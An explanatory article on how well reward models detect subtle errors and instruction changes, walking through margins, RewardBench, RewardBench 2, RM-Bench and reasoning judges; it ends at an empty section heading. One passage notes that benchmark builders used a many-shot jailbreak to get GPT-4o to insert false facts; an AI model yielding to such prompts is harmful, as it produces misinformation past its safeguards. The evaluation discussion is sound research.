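# How reliably reward models distinguish subtle differences in instructions and response quality

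## What does a reward model do, and what is a subtle difference?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and one or more responses, and either scores a response's quality or chooses between responses. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use reward models when they need far more judgements of quality than people could make by hand. Some tasks don't need a reward model because a program called a verifier can check the response, for example by running tests on code or comparing a sum with the known answer. Most requests, such as those for a letter, a summary or advice, have no known answer to check against, so the reward model's score is used in place of a reader's opinion.

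A reward model can score a good letter above a bad one and still give the good letter the same score when its date is wrong. It can also overlook the word "not" in an instruction. A model that does well on the standard tests may therefore be able to sort good responses from bad ones but still miss differences this small.

### From preferences to scores

In *Lecture 2* of his course on training language models, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, gives an example prompt that asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. Response A explains that air molecules scatter the shorter, blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. Response B mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff" and adds that it is basically just physics. An annotator picks A. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response together make a preference pair, and a developer trains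 the reward model on many such pairs. The curated set used to train the openly released Skywork-Reward models contains 26 million, according to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025).

The annotator may be a person or another language model. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) describes the tradeoff: human labels are expensive and hard to scale, while automated labels scale but may be lower in quality. Either kind of annotator can miss things, and the reward model learns that A beats B only from the annotator's labels.

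Developers use a trained reward model in three ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained (the policy) generates a new answer to the sky question, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the policy from moving too far from its original behaviour. Nobody reads most of these answers, so the score is the only judgement of their quality.

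Choosing the best of several answers does not change the policy. The policy generates, say, sixteen explanations of why the sky is blue, and the user receives the one with the highest score. In filtering, the policy answers thousands of different prompts, and the developer keeps only the high-scoring answers as examples for a later round of training.

### Scalar, generative and implicit reward models

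A scalar reward model outputs one number, called a score. Developers usually build one by adding a small linear layer to an existing language model, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes. The layer turns the model's internal representation at the end of the text into the score. The reward model is fast because it processes the prompt and response once and generates no text. But the score is its only output, so any feature of the response, even a single wrong word, can register only by changing that number.

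A generative reward model, also called an LLM judge, is a language model that gives its judgement in writing. Some judges answer "A" or "B" immediately and others reason first; *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trains both kinds. A judge may compare two responses or rate each on its own, in which case a program extracts the rating from the text. Whole-number ratings are coarse. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) averaged ten ratings per response from each of two commercial judges, and many pairs of responses to the same prompt still tied. Some judges use a checklist of criteria, which makes the verdict easier to audit, but Liu and colleagues point out that the verdict can still be fluent and misleading if the checklist omits an important requirement. Writing out a judgement also takes more time and computing power than producing a single number.

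The third kind exists without anybody setting out to build a reward model. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced it, shows that the resulting policy contains a reward all the same:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and β is a fixed scaling number. The trained policy gives the response probability π(y | x), and the reference model, normally the policy before this training, gives it probability π_ref(y | x). A response scores high if training made it more likely. With β at 0.1, a response whose log-probability rose by 8 gets a reward of 0.8, and one whose log-probability fell by 12 gets −1.2. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that includes such a model, notes that a tester has to run both models to compute the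 score. Implicit reward models often generalise worse than explicit ones, and *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) tries to explain the gap.

### What a margin means

Most scalar reward models learn from preference pairs through a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The quantity inside the brackets is the margin, the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. If the careful sky answer scores 3.1 and the vague one 1.1, the margin is 2. Since e^(−2) is about 0.135, the probability is 1 / 1.135, or about 88%. The model in effect predicts that 88 of 100 annotators would choose the careful answer. If the careful answer is instead compared with one that scores 2.9, the margin is only 0.2. Since e^(−0.2) is about 0.819, the probability is 1 /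 1.819, or about 55%, barely better than chance.

The margin measures how often annotators would pick one response over the other, which can differ from how much better that response is. Suppose two letters are identical except that one has the wrong date. One annotator in ten spots the error and picks the correct letter, while the other nine see no difference and choose at random. The correct letter wins 10% + 45% = 55% of the comparisons, and the margin that best fits those labels is 0.2, even if the wrong date makes the other letter useless. A reward model that gives a small margin for a small error may therefore be reproducing its labels accurately.

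Training adjusts the scores to reduce a penalty, −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), averaged over all the pairs. The penalty is 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.60 when it scores 0.2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. The strength of each pair's push on the scores is one minus the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice, which is 0.12, 0.45 and 0.88 in these cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) likens this to a built-in search for hard examples, since pairs that the model already ranks correctly with confidence hardly affect it. This should help with subtle differences, provided that the training data contain close pairs with correct labels.

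The formula also assumes that each response to a prompt has one underlying strength. Real preferences depend on context and framing, mix several qualities, and can be circular for complex material, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, as *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course observes. Giving each response a single score cannot reproduce circular preferences.

### The constant that pairwise training leaves open

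Only the margin enters the formula, and this has an odd consequence. Take any reward model and add to every score under one prompt the same number c(x), which may be different for each prompt. For two responses to prompt x:

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Adding a constant c(x) to the score of every response to a prompt x does not change the margins between responses, their ranking, the training loss or the choice of the best answer. Pairwise training therefore cannot determine c(x), and a score of 3.1 is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

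This isn't a problem for reinforcement learning, because *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that two rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt lead to the same optimal policy. It is a problem for filtering, which compares scores across prompts. In the invented example below, the developer wants to keep the two highest-scoring responses out of four.

| Response | Original score | Score with 5 added under the pancake prompt |
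|---|---|---|
| Blue sky, careful answer | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Blue sky, vague answer | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Pancake recipe, complete | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| Pancake recipe, no quantities | 0.4 | 5.4 |

With the original scores, the developer keeps the careful sky answer and the complete recipe. With the constant added, the developer keeps both recipes and drops the careful sky answer, although no comparison within either prompt has changed. A developer can determine the constant by training on ratings instead of pairs. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that if annotators rate each response from 0 to 4 and the model has to reproduce the ratings, shifting all the scores for one prompt raises the penalty.

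### Accuracy and the score for guessing

Most tests of reward models report pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used benchmark of this kind, uses this measure, on which guessing gives 50%. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), mostly uses best-of-four accuracy, in which a model passes an item only if it scores the one correct response above all three incorrect ones. Guessing gives 25%. For generative judges, *RewardBench 2* tries two methods, choosing among the four responses and rating each separately, and reports whichever works better for each judge.

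The percentage of comparisons a model wins is not directly comparable to the percentage of items it passes. Suppose each item has three comparisons between correct and incorrect responses, and a model must win all three to pass. A model that wins 90% of all comparisons passes 90% of the items if it loses all three comparisons in each item it fails, but only 70% if it loses just one in each.

Neither measure takes the size of the margin into account. A correct response that scores 0.01 higher than the incorrect one counts as much as one that scores 5 higher, so accuracy alone cannot show whether a model clearly separates two close answers or ranks them correctly by luck.

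### Three abilities

A subtle difference is one that takes up little room in the text. It may matter a great deal or not at all, and a reward model has to judge both cases correctly. This requires three abilities, each of which the sky prompt can illustrate.

A reward model should lower its score when a response gets slightly worse. Suppose we change "shorter" to "longer" in the careful answer, so that air now scatters the longer wavelengths more. The sentence is now false, but it is just as fluent and equally long. The two versions form a contrast pair, two test items that differ in one deliberate respect, so a tester can trace any change in the score to that one word. Malik and colleagues do something similar when they instruct a language model to insert subtle factual errors into its answers, though those answers may also differ from the correct ones in other ways.

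In an instruction swap, the responses stay the same, but a slight change to the prompt changes which one is right. For example, if the prompt asks for one sentence, a sound one-sentence answer should beat a sound three-sentence answer. If the prompt asks for three sentences instead, the longer answer should win. A model that scores a response mainly on its general merits will pick the same winner both times.

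A tester should score two responses under each prompt and check whether the margin between them changes sign, because the undetermined constant cancels within each margin. If the tester scores only the one-sentence answer under both prompts, the two scores may contain different constants. Any drop after the swap would then combine the effect of the mismatch with c(x) − c(x′), a difference that pairwise training does not determine.

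**Stability under changes that should not matter.** If the prompt is reworded as "In a single sentence, why is the sky blue?", the request is the same, and the careful answer should still rank above the vague one. Ranking consistency is the share of items on which the ranking of the responses stays the same after such a paraphrase. The change can also be in the response. For example, "red" and "green" are equally good answers to a request to name a colour of the rainbow. For such questions, Malik and colleagues check that the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

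The amount of text changed does not show how much a reward model's score should change. The false sky answer differs from the true one by one word and the swapped instruction differs from the original by two, while the harmless paraphrase drops one word, replaces another and rearranges the rest. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use a graded series of substitute prompts: an unrelated prompt, one with similar vocabulary, a related prompt that asks for something else, and a rewording of the original. A good reward model should lower a response's score under the related prompt if the response no longer does what the prompt asks, and keep the score the same under the rewording, even where the related prompt shares more words with the original than the rewording does.

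A good result on one ability can therefore hide a failure on another. A model that gave every response the same score would be unaffected by paraphrasing, but it would miss every error. If its scores instead changed sharply with each altered word, it would catch the false wavelength but also reorder equally good answers for no reason. Style bias, the tendency to reward length, formatting or polish more than correctness, can involve both faults, because the score rises with a tidier layout and barely changes when a fact is wrong.

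## Why can a high benchmark score hide missed differences?

A benchmark score is an average over the comparisons that the benchmark's builders chose. If most of them pair a good response with an obviously bad one, a reward model can score above 90% even if it never penalizes a wrong date in a letter.

### What the first RewardBench contains

Before 2024, developers usually tested reward models on held-out preference pairs from earlier training projects. According to *RewardBench*, annotators disagreed about those pairs so often that accuracy was limited to between 60% and 70%. *RewardBench* instead uses 2,985 pairs, drawn mostly from existing test sets, in which people verified that the chosen response was better.

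| Section | Pairs | What separates the chosen response from the rejected one |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A stronger model against a weaker one, or a high rating against a low one |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Mostly trick questions and fluent answers to a slightly different prompt |
| Safety | 740 | Refusing against complying, with the right choice depending on the request |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code against code with a bug, or a human's solution against a model's wrong one |

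Many of the Chat pairs are easy because the chosen response is much better than the rejected one. In 100 of them, GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of the time, wrote the chosen response and Alpaca 7B, a small early model, wrote the rejected one. In another 28, the chosen response was rated 10 and the rejected one was rated 1. A much weaker model's answer tends to be worse in several ways at once, and a reward model needs to detect only one of them.

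RewardBench's Reasoning section includes 984 pairs of programs, in which the correct and faulty versions often differ by only one or two tokens (words or parts of words). *RightDiff* (2026) tests its own model on RewardBench but says that the benchmark rarely exposes insensitivity to subtle differences in content. That seems fair for prose, but the program pairs make up a third of the benchmark. The 447 maths pairs are a less convincing test of close reading. A person wrote one solution and a language model wrote the other, so a reward model could choose correctly from the writing style without finding the mistake.

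By June 2024, the eleven highest-ranked open models all scored at least 96.6% on Chat, but between 50.7% and 76.8% on Chat Hard. The best overall score was 89.0. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports a score of 95.0 for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, another model from 2024. At that level a benchmark is close to saturation, with so little room left at the top that it can hardly separate one good model from another.

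### A harder successor

Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2 in June 2025 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. It has 1,865 prompts in six subsets. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. Each prompt comes with one correct response and three wrong ones, except in the Ties subset, where a prompt can have many right answers.

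The wrong responses are often well written. In Focus, for example, a language model slightly rewrites the prompt, and answers to the rewritten versions become the wrong responses to the original. One prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, but the wrong responses competently discuss its effects on international relations, the environment and American public opinion.

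Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The highest score in the published RewardBench 2 paper is 84.1, by Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar reward model. Two systems have scored slightly higher. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.1 for a "hybrid reward", which combines a general language model's overall rating with a checklist for each prompt and programs that check explicit constraints. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.0, or 86.0 when its judge also receives material about each prompt that the standard test does not supply.

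| Subset | Prompts | INF-ORM | Skywork V2 | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 74.1 | 84.6 | 79.5 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | 41.9 | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Math | 183 | 69.9 | 77.6 | 88.1 |
| Safety | 450 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 92.2 |
| Focus | 495 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 82.7 |
| Ties | 102 | 86.2 | 81.2 | 97.3 |
| Average of the six | 1,865 | 76.5 | 84.1 | 85.1 |

A one-point lead is weak evidence of progress, because the standard error of an average near 84 is about one point if we treat the prompts as a random sample. Ordinary language models have improved much more as judges. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o scores 64.9, while Qwen3.5-27B, a 2026 model with no special training as a reward model, scores 81.1.

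### The effect of four responses instead of two

A reward model must win three comparisons per item in RewardBench 2 instead of one, so scores could drop even if models won the same share of comparisons as before.

If the three comparisons in each item were independent, a model that wins 90% of its comparisons would pass about 73% of the items (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). By the same calculation, a best-of-four score of 40% would match a pairwise accuracy of about 74%, since 0.74 cubed is roughly 0.4.

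But the comparisons are not independent, because the correct response has the same score in all three. If they were independent, a model that assigned scores at random would pass 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the items. It actually passes 25%, because each of the four responses is equally likely to score highest. Once the correct response has outscored one of the others, its score is probably high, so its chance of outscoring the second is 2/3, and its chance of then outscoring the third is 3/4. The chance of outscoring all three is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 25%.

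Blind spots tie the comparisons together even more. Suppose the prompt forbids the letter "u" and the reward model pays no attention to that. All three wrong responses then go unpunished for the same reason, and luck or some irrelevant feature decides the order of the four. As a simple model, assume that a reward model always notices the deciding difference in a share k of the items and ranks the rest at random:

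pairwise accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2

best-of-four accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4

If pairwise accuracy is 90%, k is 0.8 and the best-of-four score is 85% instead of 73%. If the best-of-four score is 40%, k is 0.2 and pairwise accuracy is 60% instead of 74%.

Errors can also be spread across items more evenly than they would be by chance. At the extreme, each failed item has only one lost comparison. The table shows how much the best-of-four score depends on these assumptions.

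| Pairwise accuracy | One loss in each failed item | Independent comparisons | Notices or guesses | Three losses in each failed item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 42% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 90% | 70% | 73% | 85% | 90% |
| 95% | 85% | 86% | 92.5% | 95% |

Without Ties, which has its own scoring rule, INF-ORM averages 74.5 on RewardBench 2, 20.5 points below its 95.0 on the first benchmark. By the limits above, it would score at least 85 if it still won 95% of its comparisons, so the format can explain at most 10 points of the drop, or fewer if the model's errors cluster. The rest must come from comparisons that are harder for INF-ORM. The subset scores also suggest that difficulty matters, since INF-ORM scores 96.4 on Safety but 41.9 on Precise Instruction Following, and both use the same format.

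For weaker models, the format could explain the whole drop. Malik and colleagues report both scores for 17 reward models they trained. Five of these score between 87% and 89% on RewardBench, and the cubes of those scores are within three points of their RewardBench 2 scores. For example, the one with the highest RewardBench 2 score, 72.6%, scores 88.9% on RewardBench, and the cube of 88.9% is 70%. Nine others score between 76% and 86% on RewardBench. Their RewardBench 2 scores are 4 to 12 points higher than the cubes of their RewardBench scores, as we would expect if their errors cluster. The remaining three models are very weak.

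This is only a rough check because the two benchmarks use different prompts. Harder prompts could lower the scores while clustered errors raise them, and these effects could cancel out. A tester could separate the two effects by scoring the same RewardBench 2 items both as three pairs and as one choice among four.

### Overlap with training data and tuning to the test

INF-ORM scores well below what cubing predicts, while the models that Malik and colleagues trained mostly score near or above the prediction. One possible reason is that some public models were trained on RewardBench's prompts. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* reports that the developers of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B removed 4,957 preference pairs from the training data for version 0.2 because they overlapped with those prompts. INF-ORM's training data shares an origin with Skywork's. If it still included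 the overlapping pairs, they may have inflated the model's RewardBench score of 95.0.

We can't tell from the overlap how many points it added. On RewardBench 2, where most prompts are new, a larger Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scores 75.8 in its first version and 75.3 in version 0.2, so removing the overlapping pairs made almost no difference to its performance on other prompts. Overlap can also affect scores on RM-Bench, which tests for small errors and style bias, and reWordBench, which rewords its test items, because both reuse RewardBench's prompts.

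A developer can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on any of its prompts. Suppose a team trains fifty versions of a reward model and releases the one with the highest RewardBench score. That version is probably one of the better ones, but it was probably also lucky on these particular pairs, and the luck will not carry over to new ones. Malik and colleagues suspect something like this, which they call "metric capture", because scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agree less closely for other developers' models than for the models they trained themselves, which they had not tuned to RewardBench 2. However, the models they trained also share a few base models and two sets of training data, and this alone could make the scores agree more closely.

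*Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a judge's score can rise with guidance based on a small sample of a benchmark. Without that guidance, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores 89.7% on RewardBench and 68.3% on RewardBench 2, excluding the Ties subset. The researchers used 100 cases from each subset to develop written guidance for the judge. Its RewardBench 2 score on the remaining cases rose to 86.8%, and its Safety score rose from 68.0% to 96.4%, although the model had not changed.

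The remaining cases were new to the judge, but they followed the same conventions as the 100 examples. For example, RewardBench 2 counts a refusal as the correct response to someone who wants to build a homemade tattoo gun, though a sensible judge might choose differently. Part of the gain may come from learning what the benchmark counts as correct. If so, the plain judge detected more differences than its 68.3% score suggests.

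### Wrong labels

Some of the missing points may be due to labeling errors in the benchmark. Each item has four responses, and each response has a label that could be wrong. If 2% of labels were wrong and the errors were independent, 1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8% of items would contain at least one wrong label.

Malik and colleagues checked every item by hand in the Math, Safety, Ties and Precise Instruction Following subsets. In Factuality, they kept an item only if two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on the correct response, which removed about 30% of the items, and then spot-checked the rest. In Focus, they checked the method for producing wrong responses rather than each item. Factuality and Focus contain 970 of the 1,865 prompts, so they did not check more than half of the benchmark item by item.

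Few labels in the Focus subset can be wrong, because Skywork V2 scores 98.4 on it. The Factuality labels are less certain, since the best Factuality score in the paper is 87.2 and labelling errors could account for some of the remaining 12.8 points. Even so, wrong labels are unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores, because INF-ORM does worst on Precise Instruction Following and Math, two of the subsets that people checked item by item.

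### Weak subsets behind a good average

Two scalar reward models, Eurus-RM-7b and Starling-RM-34B, score almost the same on the first RewardBench, averaging 82.8 and 82.7 over its four sections. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists their RewardBench 2 scores as 58.1 and 45.5. Both models face the same format, so it does not explain the gap of more than 12 points.

Starling's weakness was already visible in Chat Hard, where it scored 57.2 against 65.6 for Eurus. Chat Hard includes 134 pairs in which the rejected response answers a similar but different prompt. Starling chose correctly in 31.3% of them, much worse than guessing. But these pairs contribute only about 7% of the four-section average, so a model that got all of them wrong and every other comparison right would still score about 93%.

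RewardBench 2 gives each subset equal weight regardless of size, so one prompt in Ties counts almost five times as much as one in Focus. Under this weighting, the hybrid reward averages one point higher than Skywork V2 because it leads by 16 points on Ties and by more than 10 on Math, but it trails by almost 16 points on Focus. Skywork V2 is therefore the better choice for a developer who mainly wants to catch answers that drift from the question, even though its average is lower.

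## Do reward models catch a small error in a good answer?

In 2024, reward models often failed to catch a small error in a good answer, especially when the wrong answer was longer or had neater formatting. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly 40 reward models on correct answers paired with similar wrong ones. Of the 20 models with the best overall scores, 13 chose the wrong answer more than half the time when it had the more elaborate style. The best judges of 2026 make this mistake much less often.

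One of the pairs is about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer presents the thought experiment as an illustration of quantum superposition. The wrong answer differs only in saying "entanglement" instead of "superposition". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. When the wrong answer had an added clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, it scored 4.66. Pairwise accuracy counts the first comparison as a success, despite the margin of 0.01, and the second as a failure.

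### How the errors got into the answers

RM-Bench covers four subjects but deliberately inserts errors only in Chat. GPT-4o answered factual questions and then added errors to its own answers. Its training discourages false statements, so the researchers used a many-shot jailbreak, a prompt filled with examples of the unwanted behaviour. One of the 23 examples adds a third, "middle" ligament to a sentence about the knee's two cruciate ligaments, and another adds Mexico to the countries of the Amazon rainforest. Human annotators then checked that each original was correct and that each corrupted version contained an error, and dropped the prompt if either check failed.

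In Math and Code, GPT-4o made the errors itself. The researchers sampled several of its answers to each problem, checked them against known solutions or unit tests, and kept one correct and one incorrect answer. One task is to write a function that rounds to the nearest integer, with halves going away from zero. The faulty program uses Python's built-in rounding, which turns 14.5 into 14, and its longer versions include the false explanation that Python rounds halves away from zero.

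| Subject | Items | Right response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | A factual answer | The answer with an error inserted |
| Math | 529 | A solution with the right result | A solution with a wrong result |
| Code | 228 | A program that passes the tests | A program that fails them |
| Safety | 441 | Refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one | Answering the harmful request or refusing the harmless one |

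The Safety pairs don't test for small errors, since a refusal looks nothing like an answer, but they make up a quarter of the overall score. The number of Chat items is uncertain, because the paper's text gives 183 but its table of statistics gives 129.

### Three styles and nine comparisons

By default, GPT-4o tends to write detailed answers in Markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold type and lists. The researchers had it remove the markup from each answer to make a detailed plain version, then summarise the plain version to make a concise one. In Chat, the concise answers average 40 tokens and the Markdown ones more than 400.

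Each prompt therefore has three right responses and three wrong ones. Pairing each right response with each wrong one gives nine comparisons, which fall into three groups.

| Right response | Against concise wrong | Against detailed wrong | Against detailed wrong with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

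The right response is more elaborate in style than the wrong one in the Easy comparisons, matches it in the Normal ones, and is less elaborate in the Hard ones. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out that a reward model relying on length or formatting will do well on Easy and badly on Hard.

A scorer that judged answers only by style could give every concise answer 1 point, every detailed answer 2 and every Markdown answer 3. It would get all the Easy comparisons right and all the Hard ones wrong. The Normal comparisons would be ties, and breaking them at random would get half of them right. Its average would be (100 + 50 + 0) / 3 = 50%, the same as random guessing. A scorer that favored short answers would also average 50%, with 0% on Easy and 100% on Hard. So neither the average nor the Hard score alone can show whether a reward model's scores depend on the content.

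Normal accuracy is the best single measure of whether a reward model catches a small error, though the styles are not perfectly matched. In Chat, the wrong Markdown answers average 489 tokens and the right ones 423, so a preference for length would lower accuracy somewhat even here. The longer versions also differ in more than the error. The correct Markdown answer about Schrödinger's cat mentions the Geiger counter and the hammer, which the wrong one omits, so a reward model could pick the correct answer for its extra detail. The concise versions come closer to differing only in the error.

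### What 46.6% on Hard means

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average score of the models tested on RM-Bench, but its accuracy on Hard was 46.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing. This one model's Hard score is the benchmark's best-known result.

| Scorer | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 70.0 |
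| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Style only (calculated) | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Guessing (calculated) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The Skywork model's score of 89.0 on Easy is too high to come from random guessing. We can think of its margin as having a content part and a style part. In a Hard comparison, the style part favours the wrong answer, so the right answer scores higher only if the content part is larger. This happened 46.6% of the time, whereas a model that scored only style would get every Hard comparison wrong.

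If we assume again that a model either detects the deciding difference or picks at random, the Skywork model's Normal accuracy of 74.7% implies that it missed about half of the differences even when style was no distraction. Style would then have decided nearly all of the items it missed in the Hard comparisons. This estimate is rough, since it also predicts an Easy score close to 100%, which is higher than the actual score.

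The model's accuracy on small errors is probably lower than its overall score, because that score includes a 95.7 on Safety. Its average over the other three subjects is 61.5.

SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct has the highest Hard score of the top 20, but it scores lower on Easy than on Hard. It seems to favour the plainer answer, which helps in the comparisons where most reward models fail. Its Normal score is 7 points below Skywork's, so it is not better at spotting errors.

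Liu and colleagues also compared scalar reward models with the implicit rewards of DPO models trained on the same preference pairs. The implicit rewards did better on all four datasets, by 2 to 5 points, even though implicit reward models often generalise worse. The advantage seems to come from the comparison with the reference model. When the researchers used only the trained model's probabilities, accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points, to below that of the scalar models. A likely reason is that every extra token lowers the probability of a text, and dividing by the reference model's probability cancels much of this effect.

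### Where later models stand

Published scores on RM-Bench have risen a great deal since then, mostly on the Hard comparisons. Chen, Li and colleagues (*RM-R1*, 2025) trained judges that reason before giving a verdict, and *ReasonGRM* (2025) lists the Easy, Normal and Hard scores of the two largest of these judges. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, 2026) report results for two generative judges, including one they built at the Indian company Gnani.AI. Miao, Liang and Du (*AdaJudge*, 2026) report results for new scalar models.

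| Model | Kind | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | Scalar | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| AdaJudge, 8B | Scalar | 93.5 | 76.8 | 43.0 | 71.1 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B | Generative, reasons first | 86.3 | 80.5 | 70.4 | 79.1 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-32B | Generative, reasons first | 89.5 | 85.4 | 76.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM | Generative | 94.0 | 90.5 | 77.4 | 87.3 |
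| Gnani's judge, 26B | Generative, reasons first | 94.1 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 90.8 |

Gnani's judge scores 5 points higher than the Skywork model on Easy and 40 points higher on Hard. The gap between Easy and Hard, which reflects the influence of style, is 42 points for the Skywork model and 8 for Gnani's judge. By the same estimate as before, a Normal score of 92.0 means Gnani's judge detects the deciding difference in about 84% of items. The figures for Gnani's judge come from the company itself, which has not released the judge, so they need an outside check.

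The judges in this table that reason first do much better than the scalar models, but not every generative judge does. For general language models from 2024 used as judges, Chen and colleagues report averages of 61.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 72.5 for GPT-4o and 75.2 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two of the three barely beat that year's scalar models or did worse.

The comparison between scalar models and pairwise judges is also unfair, and Raj and colleagues warn that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. A pairwise judge receives both answers together, so it can detect that one has "superposition" where the other has "entanglement". A scalar model scores each answer alone and has to detect the error without the correct version. The scalar model's six scores also determine the results of all nine comparisons, while the judge makes a separate decision in each.

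A scalar model can rank sixteen answers with sixteen scores, but comparing every pair takes 120 judgements. When Raj and colleagues used their judge for training, they reduced this to sixteen judgements by arranging the answers in a ring and comparing only neighbours.

The scalar models in the table are also weak representatives of their kind. One dates from 2024, and Miao and colleagues trained theirs on only about 40,000 preference pairs. None of these comparisons includes Skywork V2, the scalar model that leads the published RewardBench 2 results. The table therefore can't show that a scalar model must perform worse.

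### Errors without a difference in authorship

JudgeBench, a 2024 benchmark, comes closer to testing correctness alone. The same model wrote both responses in each pair, and only one is objectively correct. The questions cover knowledge, reasoning, maths and code.

When the same author writes both answers, some accidental clues disappear. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes, for example, that in the maths pairs of the first RewardBench, the correct solution often has its final result in a typeset box, while the wrong one has it after the words "# Answer". A reward model could learn to choose the box. Without such clues, GPT-4o and the leading reward models reached only about 64% accuracy on JudgeBench. If they chose at random whenever they missed the deciding difference, they detected it in about 28% of the pairs.

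Raj and colleagues report scores of 88.3% for their judge and 87.4% for the larger Qwen3-Nemotron judge on a smaller set of JudgeBench pairs. Their judge's score drops to 83.7% when its output is limited to 4,096 tokens, because some judgements are cut off before reaching a verdict. In a results table, these unfinished judgements look the same as missed errors, so a tester has to count them separately.

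Scalar models look better on the Factuality subset of RewardBench 2, which includes deliberate factual errors. Skywork V2 scores 84.6, so the notice-or-guess calculation with four responses gives k = (0.846 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 79%. INF-ORM scores 74.1, which gives about 65%.

INF-ORM averages only 70.9 on RM-Bench, where guessing scores 50, compared with 25 on the other benchmark. The two benchmarks also differ in subject and format, and only RM-Bench deliberately sets style against correctness. Still, the Factuality scores show that a model that outputs one number can catch many factual errors.

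### Reasoning before the verdict

RM-R1 is meant to make judges check the content of responses before choosing between them. The judge first classifies the prompt as chat or reasoning. For a reasoning prompt, it solves the problem itself, then compares both responses with its solution. For a chat prompt, it writes a list of weighted criteria and applies them to both responses.

The judge first learns from examples of reasoning by stronger models, then trains with reinforcement learning, receiving a reward of 1 for choosing the preferred response and −1 for choosing the other.

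Training on worked examples can change which response a judge chooses, as in a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. One response was a tidy list that included "painful red or yellow skin lesions", which is not a typical symptom. A judge trained without the examples chose the list, describing it as clear and comprehensive. RM-R1 gave accuracy 40% of the weight, identified the doubtful symptoms and chose the other response.

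Chen and colleagues measured how much the reasoning itself adds. They took a model that had already learned from the worked examples and trained one copy to output only the verdict, while another copy continued to reason.

| Benchmark | Trained to give only the verdict | Trained to reason first | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 91.2 | 91.4 | 0.2 |
| RM-Bench | 76.7 | 79.1 | 2.4 |
| RMB | 65.4 | 73.0 | 7.6 |

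The gain is very small on RewardBench, where scores are already near the maximum. It is larger on RM-Bench and larger still on RMB, a third benchmark of preference pairs, so the benefit is not limited to one test. But 2.4 points is much less than the gap between the 2024 scalar models and RM-R1. Most of that gap must come from other differences, such as a stronger base model, different training data and seeing both responses. The starting model also matters, since the version of RM-R1 built on a model that already had extensive training in reasoning scores 83.9 on RM-Bench instead of 79.1.

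### Training a judge to find the decisive difference

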